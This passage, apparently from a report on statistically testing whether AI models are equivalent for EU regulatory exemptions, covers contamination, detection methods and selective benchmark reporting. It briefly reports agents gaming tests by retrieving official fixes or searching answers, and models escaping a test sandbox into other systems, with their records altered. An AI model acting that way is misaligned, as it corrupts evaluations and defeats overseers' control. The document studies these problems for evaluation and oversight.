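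If the candidate has to pass a one-sided test with a 5-point margin on all ten benchmarks, each benchmark needs about 1,070 questions for two equal models to have an 80% chance of passing overall. Testing the average of the ten scores would take far fewer questions, because the errors partly cancel out. I think the extra questions are justified when passing exempts the candidate from outside testing. The all-scores rule needs no correction for running ten tests, because a candidate that is truly beyond the margin on one benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

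### Related questions and repeated runs

These calculations treat each question as independent evidence, which is often wrong because benchmarks may have several questions about the same passage or several versions of the same problem. Miller recommends grouping related questions when calculating the standard error. If n questions are divided into groups of k, and the score differences between the models have a correlation of r within a group, the effective number of questions is n / (1 + (k − 1)r).

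MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each translated into ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. If results on translations of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,500 questions provide only as much information as about 450 unrelated ones. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

A model's score also varies by chance from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents on individual SWE-bench Verified tasks. Depending on which run they picked, a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at temperature zero, which should make a model choose its most likely output every time, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. For two such models, chance could easily produce a 4-point gap between single runs.

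Running the test several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test's writers might have chosen.

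To see the difference, take the two equal models on GPQA-diamond again and suppose that half the variation in their differences comes from randomness between runs. The 95% intervals would be:

| Runs per question | Difference in benchmark accuracy | Difference in generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 3 | ±2.5 points | ±5.1 points |
| 10 | ±1.4 points | ±4.6 points |

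After ten runs, the evaluator knows quite precisely how the models compare on these 198 questions, but not how they compare on similar ones. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A legal test of general capability should use the interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider. A company could argue for the narrower interval because the code of practice refers only to benchmark scores, but whether a model needs outside evaluators depends on its capability beyond these 198 science questions.

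NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. Across 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. But it needs more assumptions, so a regulator should probably ask for the simple averages too and look closely at any case where two AI models pass the equivalence test only under the statistical model.

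### Choosing the margin

Researchers who test AI models for equivalence have used quite different margins, and they had different reasons for them:

- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because this is about a fifth of the usual spread in scores.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points, because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.
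- *NOLLI* (2026), which tests whether models solve puzzles equally well in English and Korean, uses 10 points to match the width of its difficulty bands.

In the *NOLLI* tests, all 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test. Four of them also showed a statistically significant difference between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. These results don't conflict, because a difference can be real and still be smaller than the margin. With a 3-point margin, a model with a 4.8-point difference would have failed.

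A regulator can use statistics to work out how many questions a margin requires, but not how much extra capability is harmless. Drug regulators at least have a measurement that is linked fairly directly to what the medicine does in the body. Nobody knows how much more useful a model becomes to an attacker when it gains 2 points on GPQA-diamond, and the answer probably differs by test and risk. The choice of margin is therefore a policy decision about which mistake is worse. If equivalent models are exempt from safety testing, a large margin exempts models that are really more capable, while a small one makes honest companies pay for thousands of extra questions.

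Percentage points are also an awkward unit for the margin. Going from 50% to 52% cuts a model's errors by 4%, but going from 97% to 99% cuts them by two-thirds. Under a fixed margin of 2 points, these changes count the same. Drug regulators set their margin as a ratio, and an AI regulator could similarly limit the ratio between the two models' odds of a right answer. Whatever the unit, the regulator should choose the margin before the tests begin, and shouldn't widen it because the available benchmark is too small.

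### Drift from one model to the next

Even a sensible margin can fail if companies apply it repeatedly. Suppose each new model is 4 points better than the last on GPQA-diamond, and the rule passes any model whose score is not significantly different from its predecessor's. Each model has about a 76% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that five in a row would pass is about one in four, and the fifth model would be 20 points better than the original. Comparing the fifth model directly with the original would almost certainly reveal the difference.

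A proper equivalence test slows this drift but doesn't stop it, because five steps of just under 2 points still add up to almost 10. Medical researchers call this "biocreep", where a slightly worse treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and then becomes the standard for the next one. Regulators avoid it with generic drugs by comparing each new product with the original brand, not the latest generic.

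Appendix 2.1 of the code of practice partly provides the same solution. A model released after the code can serve as a safe reference only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A company could argue that a model which passed by comparison has completed that process, since the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the rules for the process. But the European Commission also specifies that if a reference model loses its status, the company may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process for the model that relied on it. This implies that those parts were still incomplete, so the model that relied on the comparison shouldn't qualify as a reference itself. That is the better reading, though a sentence ruling out chains of comparisons would be safer.

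Under this reading, a company can compare several generations with the same fully assessed model, and barring testing errors, their total drift from that model can't exceed one margin. The company can also put a newer model through the full assessment and use that model as the next reference. Capability may then rise by more than the margin, but only after somebody has examined the new level of risk.

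The exemption from security measures in Commitment 6 has no such fixed reference point. A company may compare its model with any model whose parameters are free to download, and the best of those keeps improving. This is less worrying, because thieves could still get something better for free as these models improve. But the comparison has to be accurate when it is made, so the company should itself run the current open model as carefully as it runs its own.

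## Contamination: checking whether a model has seen the test

Contamination is the exposure of a model to test questions or answers before or during the test. It usually raises scores. Confidence intervals account for chance variation but not for this bias, and running more questions doesn't remove it if the model has seen those too.

### Forms of contamination

A model can be exposed in several ways:

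- **Verbatim questions:** the test's own files end up in the training data, often because a developer's software copied them from a public website.
- **Paraphrases:** the training data contain the questions reworded, translated or with the names and numbers changed.
- **Leaked answers:** the training data contain solutions, for example in a blog post or a teacher's notes.
- **Synthetic data:** a developer trains on text that another model wrote, and that model either worked from the test questions or had memorised them. The developer may never have handled the test itself.
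- **Answers found during the test:** an agent with web search or access to files looks up the solution.

Some exposure is deliberate. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists, among other causes, developers training on test items to climb a leaderboard.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses a wider definition that also covers the documents a test was written from. For example, a model could have been trained on the published case reports used to write a private medical test, even if the questions never leak.

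### How much recall adds to a score

Let r be the share of questions whose answers the model recalls, and let a be its true accuracy. Its observed score is then:

S = r + (1 − r) × a

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that recalls 20% of the questions scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68, or 68%. The gain is r × (1 − a), where r is the share of questions recalled and a is the true accuracy, so it is larger for less accurate models. Recalling 20% of the questions adds 14 points for a model with a true accuracy of 30%, but only 1 point for a model at 95%.

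This assumes that recall always produces the right answer and that the recalled questions are as hard as the rest. The 60% model would gain the full 20 points if it recalled only questions it would otherwise have failed, and nothing if it recalled only questions it could answer anyway.

A model also doesn't recall everything it has seen. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out. Singh trained one copy of each model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, repeating each training record 32 times. The copies scored about 25%, the same as guessing, on tasks whose facts they hadn't seen, and 3.2 to 10.7 points more on the others. By the formula above, they recalled only about 4 to 14% of the facts they had seen. Finding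 a question in the training data therefore isn't enough to correct a score. These figures depend on the training settings, so they don't show how much a commercial model gains.

### What this does to each claim

Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 66% and the other 60%, and recall is 20% wherever there is contamination:

| Contaminated model | Candidate's true and observed score | Reference model's true and observed score | Result |
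|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 60%, 68% | 66%, 66% | The candidate seems to match or exceed a stronger model |
| Reference model | 66%, 66% | 60%, 68% | The candidate seems no more capable than a weaker model |
| Both | 66%, 72.8% | 60%, 68% | The candidate's lead shrinks from 6 points to 4.8 |

Contamination of the candidate makes an at-least claim too easy to establish and a not-above claim harder. A provider seeking an exemption that relies on a not-above claim therefore has a good reason to avoid contaminating its candidate. It has no such reason to worry about contamination of the reference model, which makes the exemption easier to get.

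Equal contamination still distorts the comparison, because it shrinks the gap between the two models' scores by the share of questions that both recall. At 50% recall, the candidate in the last row would lead by 3 points, so with a margin of 5 points and no random error, it would wrongly pass a not-above test.

Under the EU's code of practice, the reference model will usually be the company's own older model. If the company removed test material from its training data before making the new model, the old one will look too strong. The new model can also look too strong, because a public test has had more time to spread into its training data. Under the AI Act's "match or exceed" test, a provider that wants to stay out of the strict class benefits when contamination inflates its rivals' scores, and it has no way to inspect that contamination. An evaluator therefore has to check both models.

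### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Only the developer can normally do this for a closed model. The search also misses paraphrases and translations. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports widespread reworded duplicates of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, even though its developers had worked hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, such duplicates raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat.

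Benchmark authors can make the search easier by putting a marker string, a unique code, in every file. Developers can then delete any document that contains the code, and a model that can complete the code from memory has probably trained on one of the files. But a blog post that discusses a question is unlikely to include the code, so a search for it will probably miss the post. The filter also works only if developers use it.

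### Testing the model itself

An evaluator without the training data has to look for signs of exposure in the model's behavior. One sign is that the model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the benchmark, the chance that the published order gets a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. The test can miss a model that was trained on the questions separately or in another order.

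Likelihood tests check whether a model predicts a benchmark's text suspiciously well. This requires a comparison, because some text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods of this general kind on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. The best method compares the benchmark with similar text that the model hasn't seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when such text was available, but without it, differences in style could lead the method to report exposure wrongly. Another method, CoDeC, reported exposure in all 32 of its cases, although the model had trained on the data in only half of them.

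These methods also need the probability that the model gives to each token, which companies increasingly hide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, instead checked whether extra passages from the same dataset changed the model's next word. On 11 open models, their method separated seen from unseen datasets with a score of 0.95 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance. It didn't work on frontier models that they could reach only through commercial services. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied like assistants instead of continuing the text, and the results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6 didn't clearly separate old public datasets from material written in 2026. A regulator that suspects a closed reference model is contaminated therefore has no dependable statistical test to run from outside.

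Another option is to rewrite the questions and see whether the score drops. This would catch a model that had memorised only the exact wording, but Singh's results suggest it can miss much other contamination. Exposure raised scores by an average of 6.33 points on the original tasks and 6.28 on paraphrased ones, so a paraphrase check would have shown almost no drop. When Singh also changed the structure of the tasks, the gain was still 4.05 points. Less of the gain may carry over when ordinary questions are rewritten, because Singh's rewritten tasks still relied on the same association between a code and an answer.

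### GSM1k and freshly written tests

A new test that closely matches the old one gives a more direct measure of how inflated a score is. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) present in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote its problems without help from language models to match GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 passed checks for quality and the size of the answers.

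The new problems matched the old ones well. People who tried to pick out the one new problem in a set of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was probably no harder.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Mixtral-8x22b and its instruction-tuned version had the lowest and highest likelihoods of any model tested, yet their drops were similar. Memorisation therefore probably explains only part of the inflation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems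 or picked the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

The result for frontier models doesn't rule out contamination. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would gain only 1 point from recalling 20% of the GSM8K questions, and GSM1k couldn't reliably have detected a gain that small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the 95% interval for the difference between the model's scores on the two tests would be about ±1.7 points.

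An easier method is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data cutoff. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests the model had seen the older questions, but the newer ones may just be harder. Cutoffs can also be uncertain. Lau and colleagues couldn't rule out that Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had seen some of the 2026 material that was supposed to be new to them. In a parity test, the evaluator should use only questions published after the later of the two models' cutoffs. Otherwise the model with the later cutoff may have seen questions that the other couldn't have.

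The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no method covers every type of contamination, and that a later web crawl may contaminate a benchmark that is clean today. The evaluator has to repeat the check for each new model, even if the test hasn't changed.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is in the basket that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the AI Act. Its 500 tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software, so both the problems and the solutions are online. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination and faulty scoring as the reasons.

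To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given each task and its official fix, and had 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. A separate AI judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

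OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can put a value of r into the formula. The probe can also miss a model that has learned from a solution but can't reproduce it. Still, the probe's results are strong evidence that three leading developers' models had all seen part of the test, so a small gap between any two of their scores would be poor evidence that the models are equally capable.

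Faulty scoring made this worse. Experienced engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's earlier model o3 had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the automatic checks required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description. A good programmer would fail such a task, but a model that remembered the official fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months.

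OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed many of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had checks so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass, but models may have passed others because they knew or found the official fix.

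### Answers found during the test

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports direct evidence that agents find such fixes. In an experiment at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Its score fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the software's change history and restricted the internet.

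Other estimates are much lower. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that web search inflated scores by up to 4% on six public benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, NIST found that models succeeded by cheating, including by searching for answers, in at least 0.3% of its test logs. These figures aren't directly comparable, since they come from different models and tasks and count different things. But testing agents on problems with published solutions is clearly risky.

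A benchmark's author can't rule out this kind of contamination in advance, because it depends on what a model does during a given run. The evaluator should give both models the same restricted access and read the records of what they did. If the candidate can search the web but the reference model's old score came from a run without web search, the two scores aren't comparable.

Even those precautions can fail. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems, and the records of their behavior had been altered. They recommend that evaluators monitor the boundary of the test environment separately.

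Developers' reports rarely contain enough information to check any of this. Angulo and colleagues had two people assess 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% of the documents fully described how they dealt with direct exposure to the test, and none addressed all five types of contamination in the researchers' scheme. The two assessors often disagreed, so the percentages are rough. The researchers want each score published with a short form that lists the controls for each type of contamination and allows "unknown" as an answer. In a parity test, "unknown" for the reference model should count against a company that relies on that model's score.

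### Held-out and renewed tests

A held-out test, whose questions developers have never had, protects against a model's exposure to the questions. The model may still have been trained on the documents the questions were based on, or it may look up the answers during the test.

A test is also hard to keep secret once people use it, because evaluating a closed model normally means sending the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, trusting that companies don't usually train on such data, but held back a few problems in case they were wrong. For a legal test, the provider should have to either promise in writing not to store the questions or run the model on a system that the evaluator controls.

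Scores can leak information even when the questions stay secret. Suppose a provider tries 20 equally capable versions of a model on a 200-question test and keeps the one that scores highest. If any two versions disagree on 20% of the questions, luck alone would put that score about 4 points above the version's true level. A regulator should therefore limit how often a provider can take the test, and shouldn't reveal scores until the provider has chosen its final version.

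Replacing the questions regularly limits both problems. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two public benchmarks, do this by adding recent questions. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so the evaluator has to run the reference model again each time, which is possible only if that model is still available.

New questions are also expensive. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 690 questions under the assumptions used earlier. GSM1k kept 57% of the problems written for it. At that rate, each new set would need about 1,200 drafts. Writing that many may be affordable for school maths, but not for problems that take an expert days.

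### Who holds the questions: FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, shows why it matters who controls a secret test. Epoch AI presented it in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. After complaints, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was involved.

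In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on FrontierMath's problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it, for instance by learning which kinds of problem to train its model for.

Epoch AI withheld the solutions to some problems from OpenAI, which allows a partial check for contamination. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. In the hardest tier, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, and the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports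 that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did better on the hardest-tier problems that OpenAI didn't have than on those it did.

This is mild evidence against serious contamination, but the samples are small. In the easier tiers, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±15 points, so the results are compatible with no advantage or a large one. The 73 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked would also be too small a sample for a parity test. Even if two models were compared problem by problem and their results differed on only 20% of the problems, the interval for the difference between their scores would be about ±10 points.

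Withholding the solutions didn't stop shortcuts either. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of FrontierMath's hardest problems after apparently finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. The benchmark allows web search, so this was within the rules, but the problem was easier than its author intended.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because few people can check the answers. In June 2026, a year and a half after FrontierMath first appeared, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals. Public tests can have similar faults, as both versions of SWE-bench do, but outsiders can look for them. If a regulator used a secret test to grant exemptions, a provider could reasonably ask how to challenge a wrong answer key.

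A regulator could have independent experts solve every question before the test, and it could publish the questions after retiring them. Zhang and colleagues similarly promised to release GSM1k by June 2025. The regulator would need new questions for the next comparison, but providers could check the old ones and ask it to reopen a decision if they found errors large enough to change the outcome.

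## Selective reporting and tuning to benchmarks

A comparison can mislead even if neither model has seen the test. A company can report selectively, running many tests and publishing only the results that suit it. It can also tune a model to benchmarks by training or adjusting it for the format and content of known tests, which raises its scores more than its wider ability. A complete set of results would correct for selective reporting, but tuning changes the model itself, which makes it much harder to tell how much of a score reflects wider ability.

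### The choices open to a developer

A developer makes at least six choices before a score reaches a regulator, and each can push the result in either direction:

| Choice | To make a model look stronger | To make it look weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Report the tests it does well on | Report the tests it does badly on |
| Comparison model | Compare it with a weak rival | Compare it with the strongest-looking model that the rule allows |
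| Settings | Use refined prompts and a large token budget | Use plain prompts and a small budget |
| Attempts | Allow several tries and report the best run | Allow one try and report the worst run |
| Variant | Test a version adjusted for the benchmark | Test an early version |
| Date | Test after the last round of training | Test before it, or just after a rival's release |

None of these practices requires reporting a false number. For example, a model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, and a developer could honestly report either figure. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that developers rarely disclose many of the settings that affect scores.

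A missing score is hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no results on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the Indian models in the study did best. The most likely reason is saturation, meaning that top models all score near the maximum, but a developer may also drop a test because of its cost or because a poor result would hurt its marketing.

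Some evidence suggests that companies are honest about the scores they publish. Epoch AI compared companies' own GPQA scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. For instance, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI got 84.5%. But Epoch AI's standard error was 2.2 points, so a company could have inflated its score by 3 or 4 points without failing the check. The check also doesn't cover tests that a company ran but didn't report.

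### The best of N equal variants

Picking the best result raises the score even when the models are equally capable. If N variants have the same true ability and their scores differ only by chance, the probability that all N scores fall below a given level is the probability for one score raised to the power N. A single score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The chance that ten scores all meet this condition is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so the best of ten will be at least 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time.

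The table shows the average gain for two tests. The gains for GPQA-diamond are calculated assuming that any two variants disagree on 20% of the 198 questions, which gives each score a random error of about 2.2 percentage points. The gains in the last column are for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. They are calculated assuming 3,000 votes per variant, evenly matched opponents and no ties, which gives a standard error of about 6.3 points on the leaderboard's scale.

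| Variants tested | Average gain in standard errors | Gain on GPQA-diamond | Gain on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.1 | 14 |

Most of the gain from picking the best score comes from the first few variants. An ordinary error bar doesn't account for this gain, because it assumes nobody picked the score for being high. A 95% interval around the best of 27 scores would exclude the variant's true score about half the time.

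The company can remove the bias by testing the chosen variant again on new questions. Rerunning it on the same questions removes only part of the bias, because the variant's high score may be partly due to how well those questions happened to suit it.

### Chatbot Arena and its private variants

On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores, and a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company whose models are ranked on Chatbot Arena.

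"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that some companies privately tested many unreleased model variants and published only the score of the one they released. In the first three months of 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images.

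Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they estimated the benefit indirectly. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. They also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

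Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test variants privately, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and said the bias disappears as new votes come in. It also noted that the identical copies' error bars overlapped. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation's result depended entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed.

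Arena is right about the size of the bias from chance alone, since 11 points is close to the 14 in the table above. Picking the best of 20 variants would add 50 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance produces with 3,000 votes. So most of the simulated gain must come from assumed real differences between the variants. Arena regards that gain as harmless, because benchmarks are meant partly to help companies find their best models. But the criticism stands even though the error bars overlap, because the two copies differed only by chance, and a company that published the higher score would have benefited from luck.

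The programmer and blogger Simon Willison also objected that the reply skipped what he saw as the main issue, which is that companies can test dozens of models, publish the winner and hide the rest. Arena did promise that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. That is a sensible fix when a variant scored highest by chance, but it doesn't help when a variant is better at winning votes and no better at anything else.

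Developers may consider a model variant weaker even though it scores higher on a benchmark. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), one configuration of the image generator scored 0.92 on GenEval, a public test, while the version that the developers released and considered stronger scored 0.85.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

In April 2025, Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which wasn't the model Meta had released.

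The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The operators said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when the operators tested the released version, it ranked about 32nd, behind much older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

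The problem extended beyond one leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. No single model produced all the scores in a table compiled this way. Combining them into an average or a capability index would be especially misleading, because such measures are meant to summarize the performance of one model.

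Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory couldn't properly use the experimental version's score as the released version's score. A regulator can enforce this only if it knows which version produced each score.

### The reverse choices for a not-above claim

Meta wanted a high score, but a company seeking an exemption by claiming that its new model is no more capable than its old one would report the new model's worst run and the old model's best.

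A candidate that is truly 5 points better than its reference model should pass a GPQA-diamond test with a 5-point margin only 5% of the time if the company runs each model once and reports the results. If the company instead runs each model ten times and reports the candidate's lowest score and the reference model's highest, the reported gap shrinks by about 4.9 points on average, and the candidate passes about 45% of the time. These figures assume, as before, that the models disagree on 20% of questions and that half the variation in their differences comes from randomness between runs. Every reported score would be real, and a regulator who reran each model once would probably get results within the usual range.

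Choosing which benchmarks to report is an even more effective way to satisfy the code's all-scores rule. A company could run twenty benchmarks and report only those on which the candidate scored lower, which would always meet the rule.

The choice of reference model is less clearly an abuse. A company with two older models that both passed a full safety assessment can reasonably compare the new one with the stronger of them, but not with whichever got the luckier score. The security exemption in Commitment 6 of the code makes it easy to pick a reference with a lucky score, because the company can use any downloadable model. If 27 downloadable models are exactly as capable as the candidate, the highest-scoring one will beat it by about 4.5 points on GPQA-diamond, on average. The company should therefore have to name its reference model first and then test both models again.

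### Training on the test task

Tuning can distort a comparison even when a company reports every result. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call one broad form of tuning "training on the test task". A developer might add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The model doesn't have to see the actual test questions, and the researchers don't regard the practice as cheating.

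They measured its effect on 56 open base models, which are models without the later training that turns them into chatbots. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the computing used in training, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The important number is θ, the newer models' average lead over older ones trained with the same amount of computing.

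On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the lead was 7 points. On GSM8K's school maths problems it was 19. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training: about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Both leads practically vanished:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, in points | Remaining difference after equal training |
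|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The most telling results are for ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The usual scoring method checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but they led by more than 11 points when the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D. The questions hadn't changed, so the newer models must have gained the lead by being better at taking multiple-choice tests, not by memorising the questions.

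The last three benchmarks are in or close to the basket that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the AI Act. Equal training removed the lead on GPQA but not on the other two, perhaps because the training didn't fit those tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, whereas the training questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining difference was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Most of these models were also too weak for the harder tests, so the results are weak evidence of how much tuning affects frontier models.

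Equal training changed models' MMLU rankings by 4.8 places on average, and one model's by 16. A parity test between an old reference model and a new candidate could easily give the wrong result if one was much better prepared for the benchmark than the other.

### Preparing for tests with newer methods

Developers have since found more deliberate ways to prepare for benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) openly describes one, in which a developer scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a program to predict those scores, and uses that program to select training data from a much larger collection.

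*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a contamination check that compared 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, to find copies and close paraphrases. Such a check can find leaked questions, but it can't remove the advantage a model gets from practising on over a thousand tasks of the same general type.

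Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original.

Wang and Heckel then trained all the models in the same two steps. They first trained each model on a single problem with a known answer, to teach it the format. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Afterwards, the average lead had almost disappeared. Models did nearly as well on a half of the test that the researchers had kept out of the training, which suggests that the result was not mainly due to contamination from training on the test's own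 questions.

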